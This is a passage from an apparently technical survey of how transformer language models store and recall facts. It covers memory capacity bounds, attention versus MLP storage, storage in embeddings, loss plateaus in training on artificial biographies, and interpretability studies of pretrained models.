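The plain sum does not reach this limit because its right scores vary as much as its wrong ones. Among P right scores, the lowest is about √(2 log P) below the average, and it must exceed a wrong score of about √(2 log P). The average right score must therefore be about 2√(2 log P), which requires d² to be about 8P log P. Near the limit, the best weights bring every right score to just above the largest wrong score, with little spread. Giorlandino and colleagues saw this pattern in matrices trained with Adam. The wrong scores kept the bell-shaped distribution they have in a plain sum, while the right scores moved to its upper edge.

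Barnfield and colleagues built a memory that reaches the limit by correcting the plain sum of outer products. They reserve a small share of the dimensions and store every pair in the rest. Most inputs then return the right answer. The reserved dimensions hold extra outer products only for the few inputs that fail or nearly fail.

The proof that no matrix can do better extends the kind of argument that ruled out additive votes for the World Cup finals. Each comparison between a right and a wrong answer is a linear inequality in the matrix's entries. Above the threshold, one can multiply some of these inequalities by positive numbers and add them so that every entry cancels. The result is 0 > 0, which is false, so no matrix can satisfy all the inequalities.

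These formulas give the following limits, along with a weaker criterion explained below:

| Memory | d = 100 | d = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One-hot embeddings | 100 | 1,000 |
| Random embeddings, plain sum | 230 | 13,200 |
| Random embeddings, best weights | 755 | 46,500 |
| Random embeddings, right answer only in the top 1 per cent | 1,230 | 123,000 |

The formulas are exact only as d goes to infinity, and small memories hold more facts than the formulas predict. Barnfield and colleagues conjecture that a more precise threshold is d² = P(2 log P − 3 log log P), which would raise the limit for d = 100 from 755 to about 1,200. They fitted the coefficient of the last term to simulations in seven dimensions and got −2.97, close to the conjectured −3.

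Giorlandino and colleagues also calculated how much capacity falls when the value weights are built from two narrow matrices, as in real transformers, which limits their rank. P log P can reach 0.50 d² at full rank, 0.46 d² at half rank and 0.31 d² at quarter rank. For d = 100, that corresponds to about 755, 700 and 500 associations. They proved that matrices of limited rank can store this many. Their proof that such matrices cannot store more covers only a simplified problem in which each input has its own separate set of wrong answers, though the two problems behaved alike in simulations.

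The limit also depends on what counts as successful recall. Ranking the right answer near the top may be enough if later layers can refine the result. Barnfield and colleagues analysed a criterion under which the right answer's score must exceed the average of a chosen top share of the wrong scores. This guarantees that the right answer is among the top candidates, and it removes the logarithm, so capacity grows in proportion to d². The limit is about 0.123 d² for the top 1 per cent and about 0.246 d² for the top 10 per cent, with failures for a vanishing share of inputs. But the top 1 per cent of 123,000 candidates still contains over a thousand possible answers, so a model that has to name the capital of France needs to meet the stricter criterion by its last layer.

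### Storing facts in attention or in an MLP

Nichani and colleagues proved that an MLP with m hidden units can store about md associations, up to logarithmic factors, so a wide enough hidden layer can store more than d² without a larger embedding dimension. Their construction uses the hidden layer to raise overlaps to a higher power. In 100 dimensions, two random vectors typically overlap by about 0.1. Cubing reduces this to 0.001 but leaves a vector's overlap with itself at 1. A finite number of hidden units can only approximate the power, which leaves noise of order √(P/(md)) when P associations are stored and limits P to about md. The proof assumes a polynomial activation function of sufficiently high degree.

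They also trained such memories with cross-entropy loss and searched for the largest set that each could learn with at least 99 per cent accuracy. For the matrix, d² had to grow as P log P, as did md for the MLP, which used the standard ReLU activation. When the number of possible answers was fixed at 32, the MLP's md had to grow only in proportion to P.

A factual question has a subject and a relation, so a transformer has to combine two inputs. Nichani and colleagues give two constructions for one softmax attention layer, and both recall every fact in the table.

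The first is the voting scheme with many attention heads, which needs no MLP. A wrong answer overlaps with the sum of a relation's D answers by about √(D/d), and with the sum of a subject's R answers by about √(R/d), so d must be somewhat larger than both R and D. The combined width of the attention heads must also be somewhat larger than S + R, to separate the subjects and relations from the noise tokens. This takes about (S + R) × max(R, D) attention weights, ignoring constants and logarithms. With 64 subjects, 16 relations and a separate answer for every fact, that is 80 × 64 = 5,120 weights for 1,024 facts. Attention alone comes close to one weight per fact only when each relation has few possible answers compared with the number of relations.

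In the second construction, attention passes the sum of the subject and relation vectors to an MLP, which stores the answer to each pair. The MLP then needs only about S × R weights, or 1,024 in the example. The heads still need a combined width of about S + R to ignore the noise tokens, and the MLP must have at least as many hidden units as there are questions with the same answer.

Nichani and colleagues found the same trade-off when they trained one-layer transformers of many shapes with Adam. The largest table a model could learn grew in proportion to the model's total number of weights. This held for different numbers of heads, whether each relation had eight possible answers or a separate answer for every subject, and whether there were as many relations as subjects or far fewer. On a fixed table of 1,024 facts, MLP weights could replace attention weights and accuracy stayed nearly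 perfect, as long as enough attention weights remained to filter the prompt. Training can therefore find weights that use the available capacity well, but these experiments do not establish that the weights resemble either construction.

No method could do much better, because a table of arbitrary facts cannot be compressed. If each of 1,024 facts has eight possible answers, there are 8^1,024 different tables, and a memory needs at least 3,072 bits to distinguish them. Nichani and colleagues proved a more general bound, which requires at least

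SR log D + (1 − c) RD log(|V|/D)

bits, where |V| is the size of the vocabulary and c is a constant between 0 and 1. The first term is the cost of choosing an answer for each fact, and the second is the cost of recording which answers belong to each relation. The bound holds when there are many more subjects than possible answers per relation.

Comparing weights with bits requires knowing how precise each weight must be. Nichani and colleagues showed that the matrix memory still works when each weight is rounded to about log d bits. The number of bits it uses therefore exceeds the minimum only by logarithmic factors.

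When some facts are more common than others, a memory too small to hold them all should keep the most common ones. If the frequency of the i-th most common fact falls as i^(−β), with β above 1, the loss with a memory of B bits is at least on the order of B^(1−β). For β = 2, ten times the memory reduces this minimum loss tenfold.

These lower bounds count only the weights of the memory. They treat the embeddings as fixed vectors chosen before the facts, so the embeddings cannot hold any of the information.

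### Storing facts in the embeddings

If training can change the embeddings, the embeddings can store the facts. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) studied a table of S subjects and R relations, where each relation pairs every subject with a different answer from the same set of S answers. They proved that one transformer layer can recall the whole table with an embedding dimension of 6R log S + 1 and an MLP whose width also grows only as R log S. The embedding dimension is therefore logarithmic in the number of subjects, whereas the attention-only construction with fixed embeddings needs d to exceed D, which is S here.

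The construction divides each subject's embedding into R blocks, one per relation, and each block contains a code for the answer to that relation. The embedding of the 1986 World Cup has a code for Argentina in the "champion" block and one for West Germany in the "runner-up" block. The 1990 embedding has them the other way round. The MLP uses the relation to select one block and suppress the others. Because it reads only that block, relations can share answers in any pattern, including this crossed one, which additive votes cannot store. The selection can also work without an MLP if each relation has its own attention head.

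Geometric storage resembles additive voting. In the linear attention model, the value weights turn the vector for France into a combination of the vectors for Paris and Macron. In geometric storage, the embedding of France already contains this combination. The main difference is that in geometric storage the model uses the relation to select one of the subject's answers, instead of to add more votes.

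Trained models come close to this design. Ravfogel and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on 4,096 subjects with 2 to 16 relations. With 16 relations, models with trainable embeddings learned all 65,536 facts once d reached 128. When the input embeddings stayed at their random starting values, the models needed d = 512.

The gap widens with the number of subjects, S. With eight relations, the smallest sufficient dimension d grew as log S for trainable embeddings. For fixed embeddings, it grew roughly as √S when the MLP's width m was 4d, and in proportion to S when m was held at 64. Both fixed-embedding rates are expected if capacity is proportional to m × d.

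To find out where the trained models kept the facts, Ravfogel and colleagues ran a freeze-and-swap test:

1. For each relation, they fitted a linear map that reads a subject's answer from its embedding.
2. They froze the MLP and all other weights except the subject embeddings.
3. They drew a completely new table of random facts.
4. They computed new subject embeddings from which the same linear maps would read the new answers.
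5. They tested the model on the new facts without any further training.

Ravfogel and colleagues report substantial accuracy on the new table. Accuracy would have been at chance if the MLP had stored the original facts, so the MLP had learned a general way of selecting an answer by relation. In models trained with fixed embeddings, the same test gave accuracy near chance. In a further experiment, the researchers changed the answer to one relation within a subject's embedding. The model's prediction for that relation changed to match, while its predictions for the other relations mostly stayed the same.

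The small dimension does not reduce the memory needed to store the facts. A table of S embeddings with about 6R log S numbers each has about 6 log S numbers per fact. Ravfogel and colleagues say that the total parameter count is similar to that of earlier constructions. In the 16-relation experiment, the input embeddings at d = 128 have 524,288 entries and the MLP has about 131,000 weights. At d = 512, where the model with fixed embeddings succeeded, the MLP has about 2.1 million weights. However, storing facts in embeddings saves computation, because the model looks up only one row of the embedding table for each token but uses the whole MLP every time.

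Geometric storage also fails differently from the linear attention model on its plateau. When Ravfogel and colleagues made the embeddings too small for the table, most wrong answers were correct for the same subject but a different relation. At d = 48, with 16 relations, the model was right 59 per cent of the time, and 84 per cent of its errors were of this kind, whereas only 0.37 per cent would be expected by chance. With fixed embeddings and similar accuracy, the share was 39 per cent.

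This is consistent with the proof that the model learns the relation first, because the task is different. Here every answer is equally common under every relation, so knowing only the relation does not help predict the answer. The subject alone narrows the choice from 4,096 answers to at most 16. This work leaves open whether a model with trainable embeddings first learns to predict from the relation alone when each relation has its own separate set of answers.

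Storing answers in the embeddings requires a much larger dimension when the model must directly answer a question that chains several relations, such as "who is the mother of the wife of x?". For a chain of k relations, the known constructions need either an embedding dimension of order R^k log S or an MLP with about S × R hidden units. If the model outputs each intermediate answer, a dimension of order R log S + k is enough, because each new token's embedding stores its own list of answers.

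### Whether training finds these solutions

Training need not reduce the number of facts a single matrix can store when the embeddings are fixed. One step of gradient descent on a simple loss that rewards only the right scores produces the plain sum. Barnfield and colleagues show that minimising cross-entropy with a vanishing penalty on large weights gives a matrix that returns every answer correctly whenever any matrix can.

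In a transformer, attention has to learn which token matters at the same time as the value weights learn the answers. *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings* examines this problem with random embeddings and a finite training set. The vocabulary has P tokens, each with its own answer, and one marked token among the L random tokens in each prompt determines the answer. The analysis covers three gradient steps from zero weights, each computed from the same n examples:

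1. A small step on the value weights. Attention is still uniform, so this step links the answer to every token in the prompt, and the link with the right token is only a small part of the update.
2. A large step on the attention weights, which uses those faint links to find out that the marked token matters.
3. A large step on the value weights, which can now link the answer mainly to the marked token.

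The second step is the bottleneck. The signal that points to the marked token shrinks as 1/(PL²), and it has to exceed the noise from overlapping embeddings and accidental patterns in the data. Without an MLP, training succeeds if

d² ≳ max{P, P^(2/3) L^(8/3) / n^(4/3)},

where ≳ leaves out logarithmic factors. The first term is the capacity limit and the second is the price of learning from limited data.

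With short prompts, the capacity limit dominates, and the model can store as many associations as its capacity allows with little more data than it takes to include every token once. With about P examples, this holds up to a prompt length of around P^(5/8), or roughly 300 tokens for a vocabulary of 10,000. For longer prompts, the second term dominates, and doubling L requires either four times as many examples or about 2.5 times as many dimensions. If the prompt length equals the vocabulary size and there are only about P examples, d has to be of order P, which removes the advantage over one-hot embeddings.

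Under gradient flow, prompt length did not affect the learning times. With a finite training set, packing facts more tightly requires more data, and so do longer prompts.

Simulations of the three steps broadly agreed with the formula. When prompt length is about equal to vocabulary size, the formula predicts that d² grows as P² with about P log P examples, and the fitted exponent was 2.02. With about P^1.5 examples, the predicted exponent was 1.32 and the fitted exponent was 1.42. These fits used the smallest dimension that gave an accuracy of 10 to 15 per cent, so they test how the required size scales but don't show how large a model must be to recall everything.

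Longer training relaxes the requirement. The researchers also trained the attention-only model with Adam for 16 passes through the data. After one pass, the results were close to what the three-step theory predicts, and with further passes, capacity scaled nearly optimally. More data and shorter prompts helped throughout, and smaller batches appeared to help too. The penalty for long prompts is therefore partly specific to early training.

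The paper also proves a lower bound for any method that accesses the data only through noisy attention outputs at the start of training. Such a method fails with fewer than about P · min(1, L/d²) examples. This confirms that prompt length and dimension affect how much data is needed. But the bound never exceeds P, and the model already needs about P log P examples for every token to appear, so the bound does not prove that long prompts require more than P log P examples.

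In a model with an MLP, a wider hidden layer allows a smaller embedding dimension, but in the simulations it increased the total number of weights because the width had to grow faster than the dimension shrank. With prompts of length about P^(1/4), the model reached the optimal scaling, with m × d proportional to P. Longer prompts again required more weights or more data.

In *Learning Associative Memories with Gradient Descent*, Cabannes, Şimşek and Bietti (2024) studied a single memory matrix and found that interference from overlapping embeddings, together with unequal token frequencies, can also make training oscillate before it settles.

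The two overlapping vectors from the background section show how this can happen. France and Japan have an inner product of 0.6, and the only possible answers are Paris and Tokyo. Suppose 90 per cent of the questions are about France. Every update that favours Paris for France also favours Paris for Japan 0.6 times as strongly. Because France is nine times as common, this side effect is initially 5.4 times as strong as the updates from questions about Japan. The model therefore becomes more confident that the capital of Japan is Paris, until its error on France has fallen to less than a fifth of its error on Japan.

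With a step size of 1, the average loss still falls steadily, from 0.69 to about 0.25 after four steps. With a step size of 50, the first step overshoots. The model now gives the correct answer for France a probability close to 1, but gives the correct answer for Japan such a low probability that the average loss jumps to 2.2. The next three steps correct the prediction for Japan, and the loss falls to about 0.0001. Cabannes and colleagues likewise found that large steps cause stronger oscillations and temporary spikes in the loss but speed up learning overall.

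When the matrix had enough capacity, the gap between the correct answer's score and the others eventually grew as the logarithm of training time, the same slow growth that the final softmax causes in linear attention. Cabannes and colleagues found that training settled on a suboptimal way of storing the associations when capacity was too small. This can happen even though the loss is convex, because when no matrix can recall every association, the weights with the lowest cross-entropy may not be the ones that recall the most associations correctly.

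## Experiments on small language models

Most of the experiments so far used a single token for each subject, relation and answer. In real text, a name usually takes several tokens, the same relation is worded in many ways, and a model has to learn the language along with the facts. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues trained ordinary softmax transformers under these conditions in *How do language models learn facts?* (2025). Their models also learned about relations first and then reached a plateau. By intervening in the training, the researchers found part of what ends this plateau.

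### Invented people and unseen wordings

Zucchet and colleagues adapted Allen-Zhu and Li's set of artificial biographies. Each invented person has a birth date, birthplace, university, major, employer and current city. The researchers drew these values independently from lists of 800 cities, 200 universities, 100 majors and 500 companies, so the model cannot infer one fact from another. The people are the subjects and the six attributes are the relations, so R = 6.

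A biography has one sentence for each attribute, in random order. Every sentence gives the person's name and the attribute before the value, as in "James Frida Zhu holds a degree in Statistics," so predicting "Statistics" requires factual recall. Each attribute has 25 wordings. For each person, the researchers trained on 20 of them and tested on the other five. The split varies by person, and a model that had memorised whole sentences would fail the test.

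To tell when a model starts to recall facts about individuals, they calculated the lowest loss a model could reach using only how common each value is. For 100 equally common majors, this baseline is log 100, or about 4.6. Averaged over the six attributes, it is about 6.8. It corresponds to the log 8 plateau in Nichani and colleagues' experiment.

The main model has eight layers, an embedding dimension of 512 and 44 million weights outside the embeddings. The researchers trained it with AdamW for 16,000 steps, using 128 biographies per step. With the standard population of 64,000 people, each person appeared about 32 times during training, each time in a newly generated biography.

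### Three phases of learning

Training went through three phases:

1. In a very short first phase, the model learned which values each attribute can take. Its loss fell to the baseline.
2. The loss then stayed at the baseline. Accuracy was close to zero, partly because the researchers counted an answer as correct only if every token in it was right.
3. Finally the loss dropped below the baseline, as the model began to connect people with their attributes. At the same time it began to give overconfident answers about people it had never seen.

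The second phase, a plateau, is the relation-only stage in a realistic model. Its length grew almost in proportion to the population, which the researchers varied from 4,000 to 256,000 people, and depended more on the data than on the size of the model. The three phases also appeared with other step sizes, batch sizes and weight decay strengths, and in models with up to 400 million weights.

A recurrent network called Hawk, which reads the tokens in order and carries a running summary forward, also went through the same three phases when it replaced attention. The plateau therefore cannot be due to the softmax or anything else specific to attention.

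Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers*, found the same order in a two-layer transformer, which learned to give an answer of the right type before it learned the right answer. They trained it on artificial sequences about 256 subjects with eight attributes each. The order held even though no single token named the attribute, and the model had to infer it from the statistics of the 80 filler tokens between the subject and the answer. The replication is not fully independent, because Alberto Bietti worked on both this study and the original proof.

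Transformers can also memorise biographies without MLPs, which the linear model leaves out. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) describes an eight-layer transformer without MLPs that learned to recall the attributes of 4,000 people perfectly after training on about 1,000 biographies per person.

The linear model correctly predicts that relations are learned before people, but it greatly overestimates the gap in learning time. In one run, Zucchet and colleagues trained a transformer on 83,000 people and reached 97.72 per cent accuracy. For that many people, with six relations and 800 answers per relation, the growth-rate formula for gradient flow predicts that relations are learned about 1,100 times as fast as people. Even if learning the relations took only 100 steps, learning the people would take more than 100,000, whereas the transformer needed at most 16,000. AdamW probably explains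 part of the difference. Another likely reason is that a transformer can reuse what it learns about one person's name when it reads another's, which the linear model with one-hot embeddings cannot do.

### Training with borrowed attention

The loss barely changes on the plateau, but the weights do. To find out whether attention was improving during this time, Zucchet and colleagues designed an experiment they call attention patching:

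1. They trained a reference model and saved copies of it at various stages.
2. They restarted training from the original initial weights.
3. At every layer, they replaced the new model's attention pattern with the one that a saved copy produced for the same text.
4. They trained the rest of the new model as usual, leaving the saved copy unchanged.

The new model had no plateau when it was given attention from a copy of the reference model saved after the plateau. When the copy came from during the plateau, later copies made the new model learn faster. The reference model's attention had therefore been improving during the plateau, even though its answers had not.

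Zucchet and colleagues explain this by how errors reach the weights. To learn where someone studied, the model has to connect an error at the university's name with the tokens of the person's name. Before attention picks out the person's name, the correction is spread over many irrelevant words and teaches the model little about the person. Attention from the answer's first token to the name rose throughout the plateau, which fits this explanation. These measurements are only correlational, but the patching experiment changes attention directly.

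We can run a similar experiment on the linear model, using the equations for 64 subjects and 16 relations. Under ordinary training from starting weights of 0.1, the subject part reaches one half at time 996. If we instead fix all attention weights from the start at the values they normally have when the subject part reaches 90 per cent, the subject part reaches one half at about time 200. The slow exponential phase disappears because the growth of the value weights no longer depends on attention growing first.

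However, fixing the value weights at their trained values and letting attention grow gives the same time of about 200. In the linear model, a token's attention and votes grow together, and supplying either one removes the delay. The linear model therefore predicts a shorter plateau after attention patching, but a shorter plateau doesn't show that attention is harder to learn than the facts.

An experiment on a different task suggests that attention plays a special role. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, trained a transformer with one layer of linear attention and an MLP to add neighbouring numbers in a list. The loss plateau disappeared when they fixed the embeddings and the attention weights at their trained values, but remained when they supplied a trained MLP instead. Multiplying the attention on the relevant numbers by ten sped up learning, and reducing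 it slowed learning. If the same holds for biographies, attention is the bottleneck, which the symmetrical equations of the linear model do not capture.

The transformer also differed from the linear model early in training. The new model did much worse with the reference model's attention patterns from steps 500 and 1,000 than with those of an untrained model. At those steps the reference model was attending to the words that indicate the attribute, and under the softmax this took attention away from the name. Learning the relations therefore slowed learning about the people, whereas in the linear model the two do not affect each other.

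In a follow-up paper, Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, derived a plateau for softmax attention under gradient flow. Their model has to predict a vector from one relevant token among L, each with d dimensions. Let w be the strength of the learned mapping from token to answer, and a the relevant token's lead in attention score over the others. Both start at zero, and early in training they follow

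dw/dt = (1 + a)/(L√d) and da/dt = w/(L√d).

The solution is w = sinh(t/(L√d)) and 1 + a = cosh(t/(L√d)). The same functions describe how a relation's value weights and attention grow in the linear model. The mapping starts to grow first, because even uniform attention gives the relevant token a share of 1/L. Attending more to that token doesn't help until the mapping is partly right. After that, each speeds up the other. In simulations the plateau grew as L^0.99 · d^0.49, close to the predicted L√d.

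Mutual reinforcement can therefore produce a plateau even with softmax, although the conservation law used in the linear proof no longer applies. The exact scaling is less robust. In a two-layer transformer trained with Adam on a version of this task, the plateau grew as L^0.80 · d^1.29. Replacing Adam with SGD made the plateau much longer and more sensitive to task difficulty.

### Common people, rare people and data schedules

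In the biography experiments described so far, every person appeared equally often. Zucchet and colleagues also made the frequency of the i-th most common person proportional to i^(−β), so that β = 0 gives equal frequencies and β = 1 gives a very uneven distribution. The plateau was shortest for β between 0.6 and 0.8, whatever the population size. The plateau lengthened again with more uneven distributions, probably because the model overfitted to a few people.

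With unequal frequencies, the model leaves the plateau sooner but then takes longer to learn about people who rarely appear in the training data. With β = 0.7 and 64,000 people, 16,000 training steps include about 23,000 biographies of the most common person but only 10 of the rarest, compared with 32 for everyone under equal frequencies. In a run with 128,000 people, 8,000 "celebrities" each appeared eight times as often as anyone else. The model learned about the celebrities well but was right about the others only around half the time.

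The distribution that gives the best final performance therefore depends on how much of training the plateau takes up. The best distribution became more uneven when the population was larger or training was shorter.

Changing the data distribution during training can avoid much of this trade-off. Zucchet and colleagues first trained on a subset of people, to shorten the plateau, and then on everyone equally. For 128,000 people, this warm-up reached 94.92 per cent accuracy.

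They used the run with 83,000 people mentioned above to check whether training on fewer people throughout would do as well. Its 97.72 per cent accuracy corresponds to only 63.26 per cent of the full 128,000, so the warm-up gain is real. The gain may not be the largest possible, because the best settings for this population lay at the edge of the range they searched.

The linear model with one-hot embeddings cannot explain this gain, because it learns each subject separately. If we train it on half the subjects first, the weights for the other half are still at their small initial values, and less training time remains to learn them. In a transformer, the attention score of a name comes from matrices that all names share. Once the model has learned to attend to the names of a few thousand people, it can also attend to the rest.

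The follow-up paper gives a mathematical version of this explanation. If one particular vector appears as the relevant token with probability p, the plateau shrinks to the order of

L√d / √(p²d + (1 − p)²).

For d = 64 and p = 0.5, the plateau is about a quarter as long as with p = 0. The model learns the answer for the repeated vector quickly, attention to the relevant position rises, and this speeds up learning for all other vectors. The advantage is temporary because the model later learns the rarer directions more slowly.

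*Less Data, Faster Training* (Liu, Goel and colleagues, 2026) offers another explanation for the benefits of repetition. On a task where the label is the product of six of the 20 input signs, a simple network learned in 1,500 steps from about 16,000 examples, but needed more than 2,000 steps when trained on all of the roughly one million possible inputs. Every step used the whole dataset, so the smaller set had no advantage in noise or in repetitions per example. In other experiments, training first on a small set with random labels gave a similar speed-up, so the benefit cannot come from learning part of the task early.

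Liu and colleagues attribute the speed-up to accidental patterns in small samples. These patterns make some layers grow faster, which speeds up other layers. Changing the starting scale or step size of individual layers removed much of the difference. They did not study factual recall, but the same mechanism could contribute to the warm-up gain.

### Why more people make the plateau longer

Zucchet and colleagues considered two possible causes of the plateau. The first is an optimisation problem. The weights may be near a saddle point, where the loss is almost flat in every direction although some directions lead downhill. The second is statistical, because one biography of a person is not enough to distinguish the details that belong to that person from those that are there by chance. The model needs several biographies of each person, and these take twice as long to appear when the population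 is twice as large. The researchers took the plateau's near-linear growth with population size as support for the statistical cause.

But optimisation alone can also produce linear growth. Gradient flow follows the exact average loss, so none of its training time comes from waiting for more examples. Yet the subject part of Li and colleagues' linear model still takes a time roughly proportional to S to learn when R is fixed, because each subject contributes only 1/S of the gradient. Applying this to the biographies is an inference from a much simpler model, but it is enough to show that we can't determine from linear growth alone which of the two causes is responsible.

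Li and colleagues' result is for plain gradient descent, but the biography experiments used AdamW, which further weakens the inference. In sign flow, their noise-free idealisation of Adam, the subject part's learning time grows at most as S^(1/4) for the embeddings they studied. Going from 4,000 to 256,000 people would then increase it less than threefold, whereas linear growth implies a nearly 64-fold increase. If optimisation explains the linear growth under AdamW, gradient noise probably contributes.

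*What the Loss Curve Misses* (Lu and Zhang, 2026) gives a simplified account of how this could work. In small batches, the average squared gradient that Adam uses to scale its updates mostly reflects noise from other examples. Each appearance of a biography therefore moves the weights by a roughly fixed amount towards the right answer, and the model recalls the fact once these movements reach a certain total. If the noise does not depend on the size of the population, every person needs the same number of biographies, and training time is proportional to the number of people. This last step is again an inference, as Lu and Zhang did not vary the population to test it.

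Their experiments show that the data alone does not determine how many biographies a model needs. They trained transformers with AdamW on people who appeared between one and 256 times. When they mixed the biographies into web text, the models rarely learned facts that appeared eight times or fewer. Recall rose from 20 to 80 per cent as the number of appearances increased from about 10 to 100.

The researchers then repeated the training with the same biographies in the same order, but with matrix multiplications rounded to a 4-bit format. To reach the same recall, the models needed 1.32 times as many appearances when they trained on biographies alone, and 1.52 times as many with web text. Rounding only the gradient calculations also raised the number, and adding random noise of the same size to ordinary gradients had the same effect. Noise in training can therefore delay learning even when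 the text is the same.

Attention patching is also hard to reconcile with a purely statistical cause. The patched model was trained on no more biographies of each person than an ordinary one, so if it only needed more examples, it should still have had a plateau. However, the patched-in attention contained information learned from data about which words matter. A weaker statistical explanation therefore remains possible, in which the model needs many examples to learn that names matter rather than to learn about each individual.

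Sahasrabudhe (2026), in *Marginals Before Conditionals*, measured the shape of the loss during a similar plateau. In the task, a six-character string narrows the target to between 3 and 36 candidates, and a two-character code selects the right one. A four-layer transformer quickly learned the candidates for each string and then stalled at the loss of a uniform guess among them. The loss curved upwards in some directions, with a curvature of up to 2.8, and slightly downwards in others, at about −0.005. The model was therefore near a saddle point with a very shallow descent away from it.

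With 10,000 training examples, the plateau lasted about 1,600 steps whether each string had 5, 10, 20 or 36 candidates. Its length grew somewhat faster than linearly with the number of examples n, as n^1.19. Measuring a saddle point confirms that the optimisation problem Zucchet and colleagues described can occur, but it does not rule out a statistical contribution.

Sahasrabudhe's changes to the batch size and step size test the two causes more directly. If the model only needs to see enough examples, a larger batch should shorten the plateau in steps without changing the number of examples. If training follows gradient flow, a larger batch should leave the number of steps unchanged. Increasing the batch from 64 to 512 reduced the plateau from 7,200 steps to 1,000, while the number of examples stayed between 410,000 and 512,000. This result favours the statistical prediction over noise-free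 optimisation.

Raising the step size about sevenfold lengthened the plateau from 2,100 steps to 7,550. Gradient flow predicts a shorter plateau, and the length should not have changed if the model only needed more examples. Sahasrabudhe's explanation is that noise keeps the model near the saddle point, and larger steps amplify the noise. Most of these results come from single runs with AdamW, and where Sahasrabudhe repeated runs, the plateau length varied considerably. Still, the results agree with Lu and Zhang's finding that noise delays learning, and they make a combination of slow optimisation and noisy gradients a more plausible cause than either alone.

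## What is seen inside pretrained language models

Researchers have also looked inside language models trained on ordinary text. Some studies look for patterns in a model's internal activity or its answers. Others change a weight, an internal state or the prompt and check whether the answer changes. The difference matters because information that researchers can read in a model's activity may have no effect on its output.

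### Where the facts are

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* that an MLP works like a lookup table, in which each hidden unit responds to certain patterns in the text and adds a particular vector to the output. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) disturbed the embedding of the subject, restored the model's internal states one at a time, and checked which of them brought back the right answer. Restoring the outputs of middle-layer MLPs at the subject's last token had a strong effect. The researchers could also change a single fact by editing the weights of one such MLP.

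Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) blocked attention between chosen token positions to trace how a fact reaches the model's answer. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* describes three steps. MLPs gather facts about the subject at its last token, attention carries the relation to the last token of the prompt, and later attention heads extract the answer from the subject's last token. If the relation comes after the subject, the model gathers these facts before it processes the relation.

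*Relation Before Entity* (Agarwal, 2026) tested the route with a different intervention in four models of about 3 to 8 billion parameters. Agarwal copied the internal state at one position and layer from one prompt into another. For example, the state at "Japan" could replace the state at "France" in a prompt that asks for the capital of France. In early and middle layers, swapping the state at the subject's token changed the answer to the one for the new subject in 90 to 100 per cent of cases, while swapping the state at the last token did so in only about 2.4 per cent. In late layers the results reversed, with 2 to 4 per cent for the subject's token and 88 to 97 per cent for the last token.

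This confirms that information about the subject stays at the subject's position until late in the computation. The crossover came between about 60 and 90 per cent of the way through the layers, depending on the model. But the swap replaces the whole state, so it doesn't show whether an MLP or an attention head put the information there. The 83 test pairs included grammatical tasks, such as past tenses, as well as facts.

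At the last token, the relation takes effect in earlier layers than the subject does. When Agarwal pasted in the last-token state from a prompt about the language of Japan, the typical new answer was "French" in middle layers, which applies the new relation to the old subject, and "Japanese" in late layers. The two effects were 10 to 16 layers apart. This is the order of steps within a single prompt, and it does not show which part the model learned first.

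More recently, *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (Popovič and Färber, 2026) reviewed evidence that retrieval is spread over several mechanisms at the subject, relation and last-token positions. *Summing Up the Facts* also cites a finding that successfully editing a fact in a layer does not reliably show that the model stores the fact there. This finding weakens one of the original arguments that the middle MLPs store facts, but not the evidence from restoring internal states.

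Popovič and Färber's own experiments are observational. They trained linear classifiers to recognise which of five relations a text expressed, using activity just before the answer and five examples of each relation. The classifiers were about 90 per cent accurate when given everything the attention heads had added at that position, and about 65 per cent accurate when given only what the heads had taken from the subject's last token. Guessing would give 20 per cent. Much of the information about the relation therefore comes from other words, as it does in the small model.

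MLPs also store word associations that interfere with factual recall. Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024), in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, prompted Pythia-1B with "Madrid is located in". The model assigned a probability of 0.499 to "the" and only 0.079 to "Spain". When they kept only the directions with the largest singular values in some MLP weights, the probability of "the" fell to 0.027 and that of "Spain" rose to 0.300. The discarded directions had mainly supported words that often follow "in", whatever the subject.

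### What the missing MLP costs

The linear attention model has no MLP, so it leaves out the step that gathers facts about the subject. Its value weights are applied to the raw vector for France, whereas in a large model they are applied to a vector to which earlier MLPs have already added information. The linear attention model may still describe the next step, in which attention uses the enriched vector to add support for particular answers.

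Ravfogel and colleagues found that in their small models, a subject's embedding held the answers to several relations at once, and the MLP selected one. They think the same structure could arise in the intermediate layers of a large model, particularly when the subject's name takes several tokens. The facts gathered at the subject's last token would then serve the same function as the trained embedding in the small models. In that case, the large model's MLPs would store facts in some layers and select among them in others.

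The learning times are harder to apply to large models. In the linear model, a vote is the product of an attention weight and a value weight. If recall also needs an MLP, its strength depends on three sets of weights. Three equal weights that start at 0.01 and follow du/dt = u² take 99 units of time to reach 1, whereas two equal weights that start at the same value and follow du/dt = u take 4.6. Real transformers also pass the original vector around each MLP, which can shorten such delays, and their weights do not all start near zero. The small model's formulas therefore cannot predict how long a large model takes to learn.

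### Separate contributions from subject and relation

In the small model, the subject and the relation each raise the scores of a set of answers, and the right answer is the one in both sets. *Summing Up the Facts* looked for the same pattern in Pythia-2.8b, a model with 2.8 billion parameters. Every attention head in a transformer adds a vector to a running total, and the final scores are almost linear in that total. The researchers could therefore calculate how much each head raised the score of each answer, and how much of this came from each token in the prompt. This part of the study is observational.

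They found heads of several types:

- *Subject heads* drew more than ten times as much support for the right answer from the subject as from the relation. They responded to the subject even when their information was irrelevant. On the prompt "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one still raised the score of "basketball", just as France votes for Macron in a question about its capital.
- *Relation heads* did the opposite. For a question about a country they supported many countries, and changing the subject made little difference to which ones.
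- *Mixed heads* drew on both. Their support from the subject favoured the right answer, and their support from the relation went to many answers of the right kind.

The MLPs at the last token behaved like relation heads and gave the right answer no advantage over other answers of the same kind. Patching the strongest relation heads did not reduce average performance, which suggests that these heads ignore the subject.

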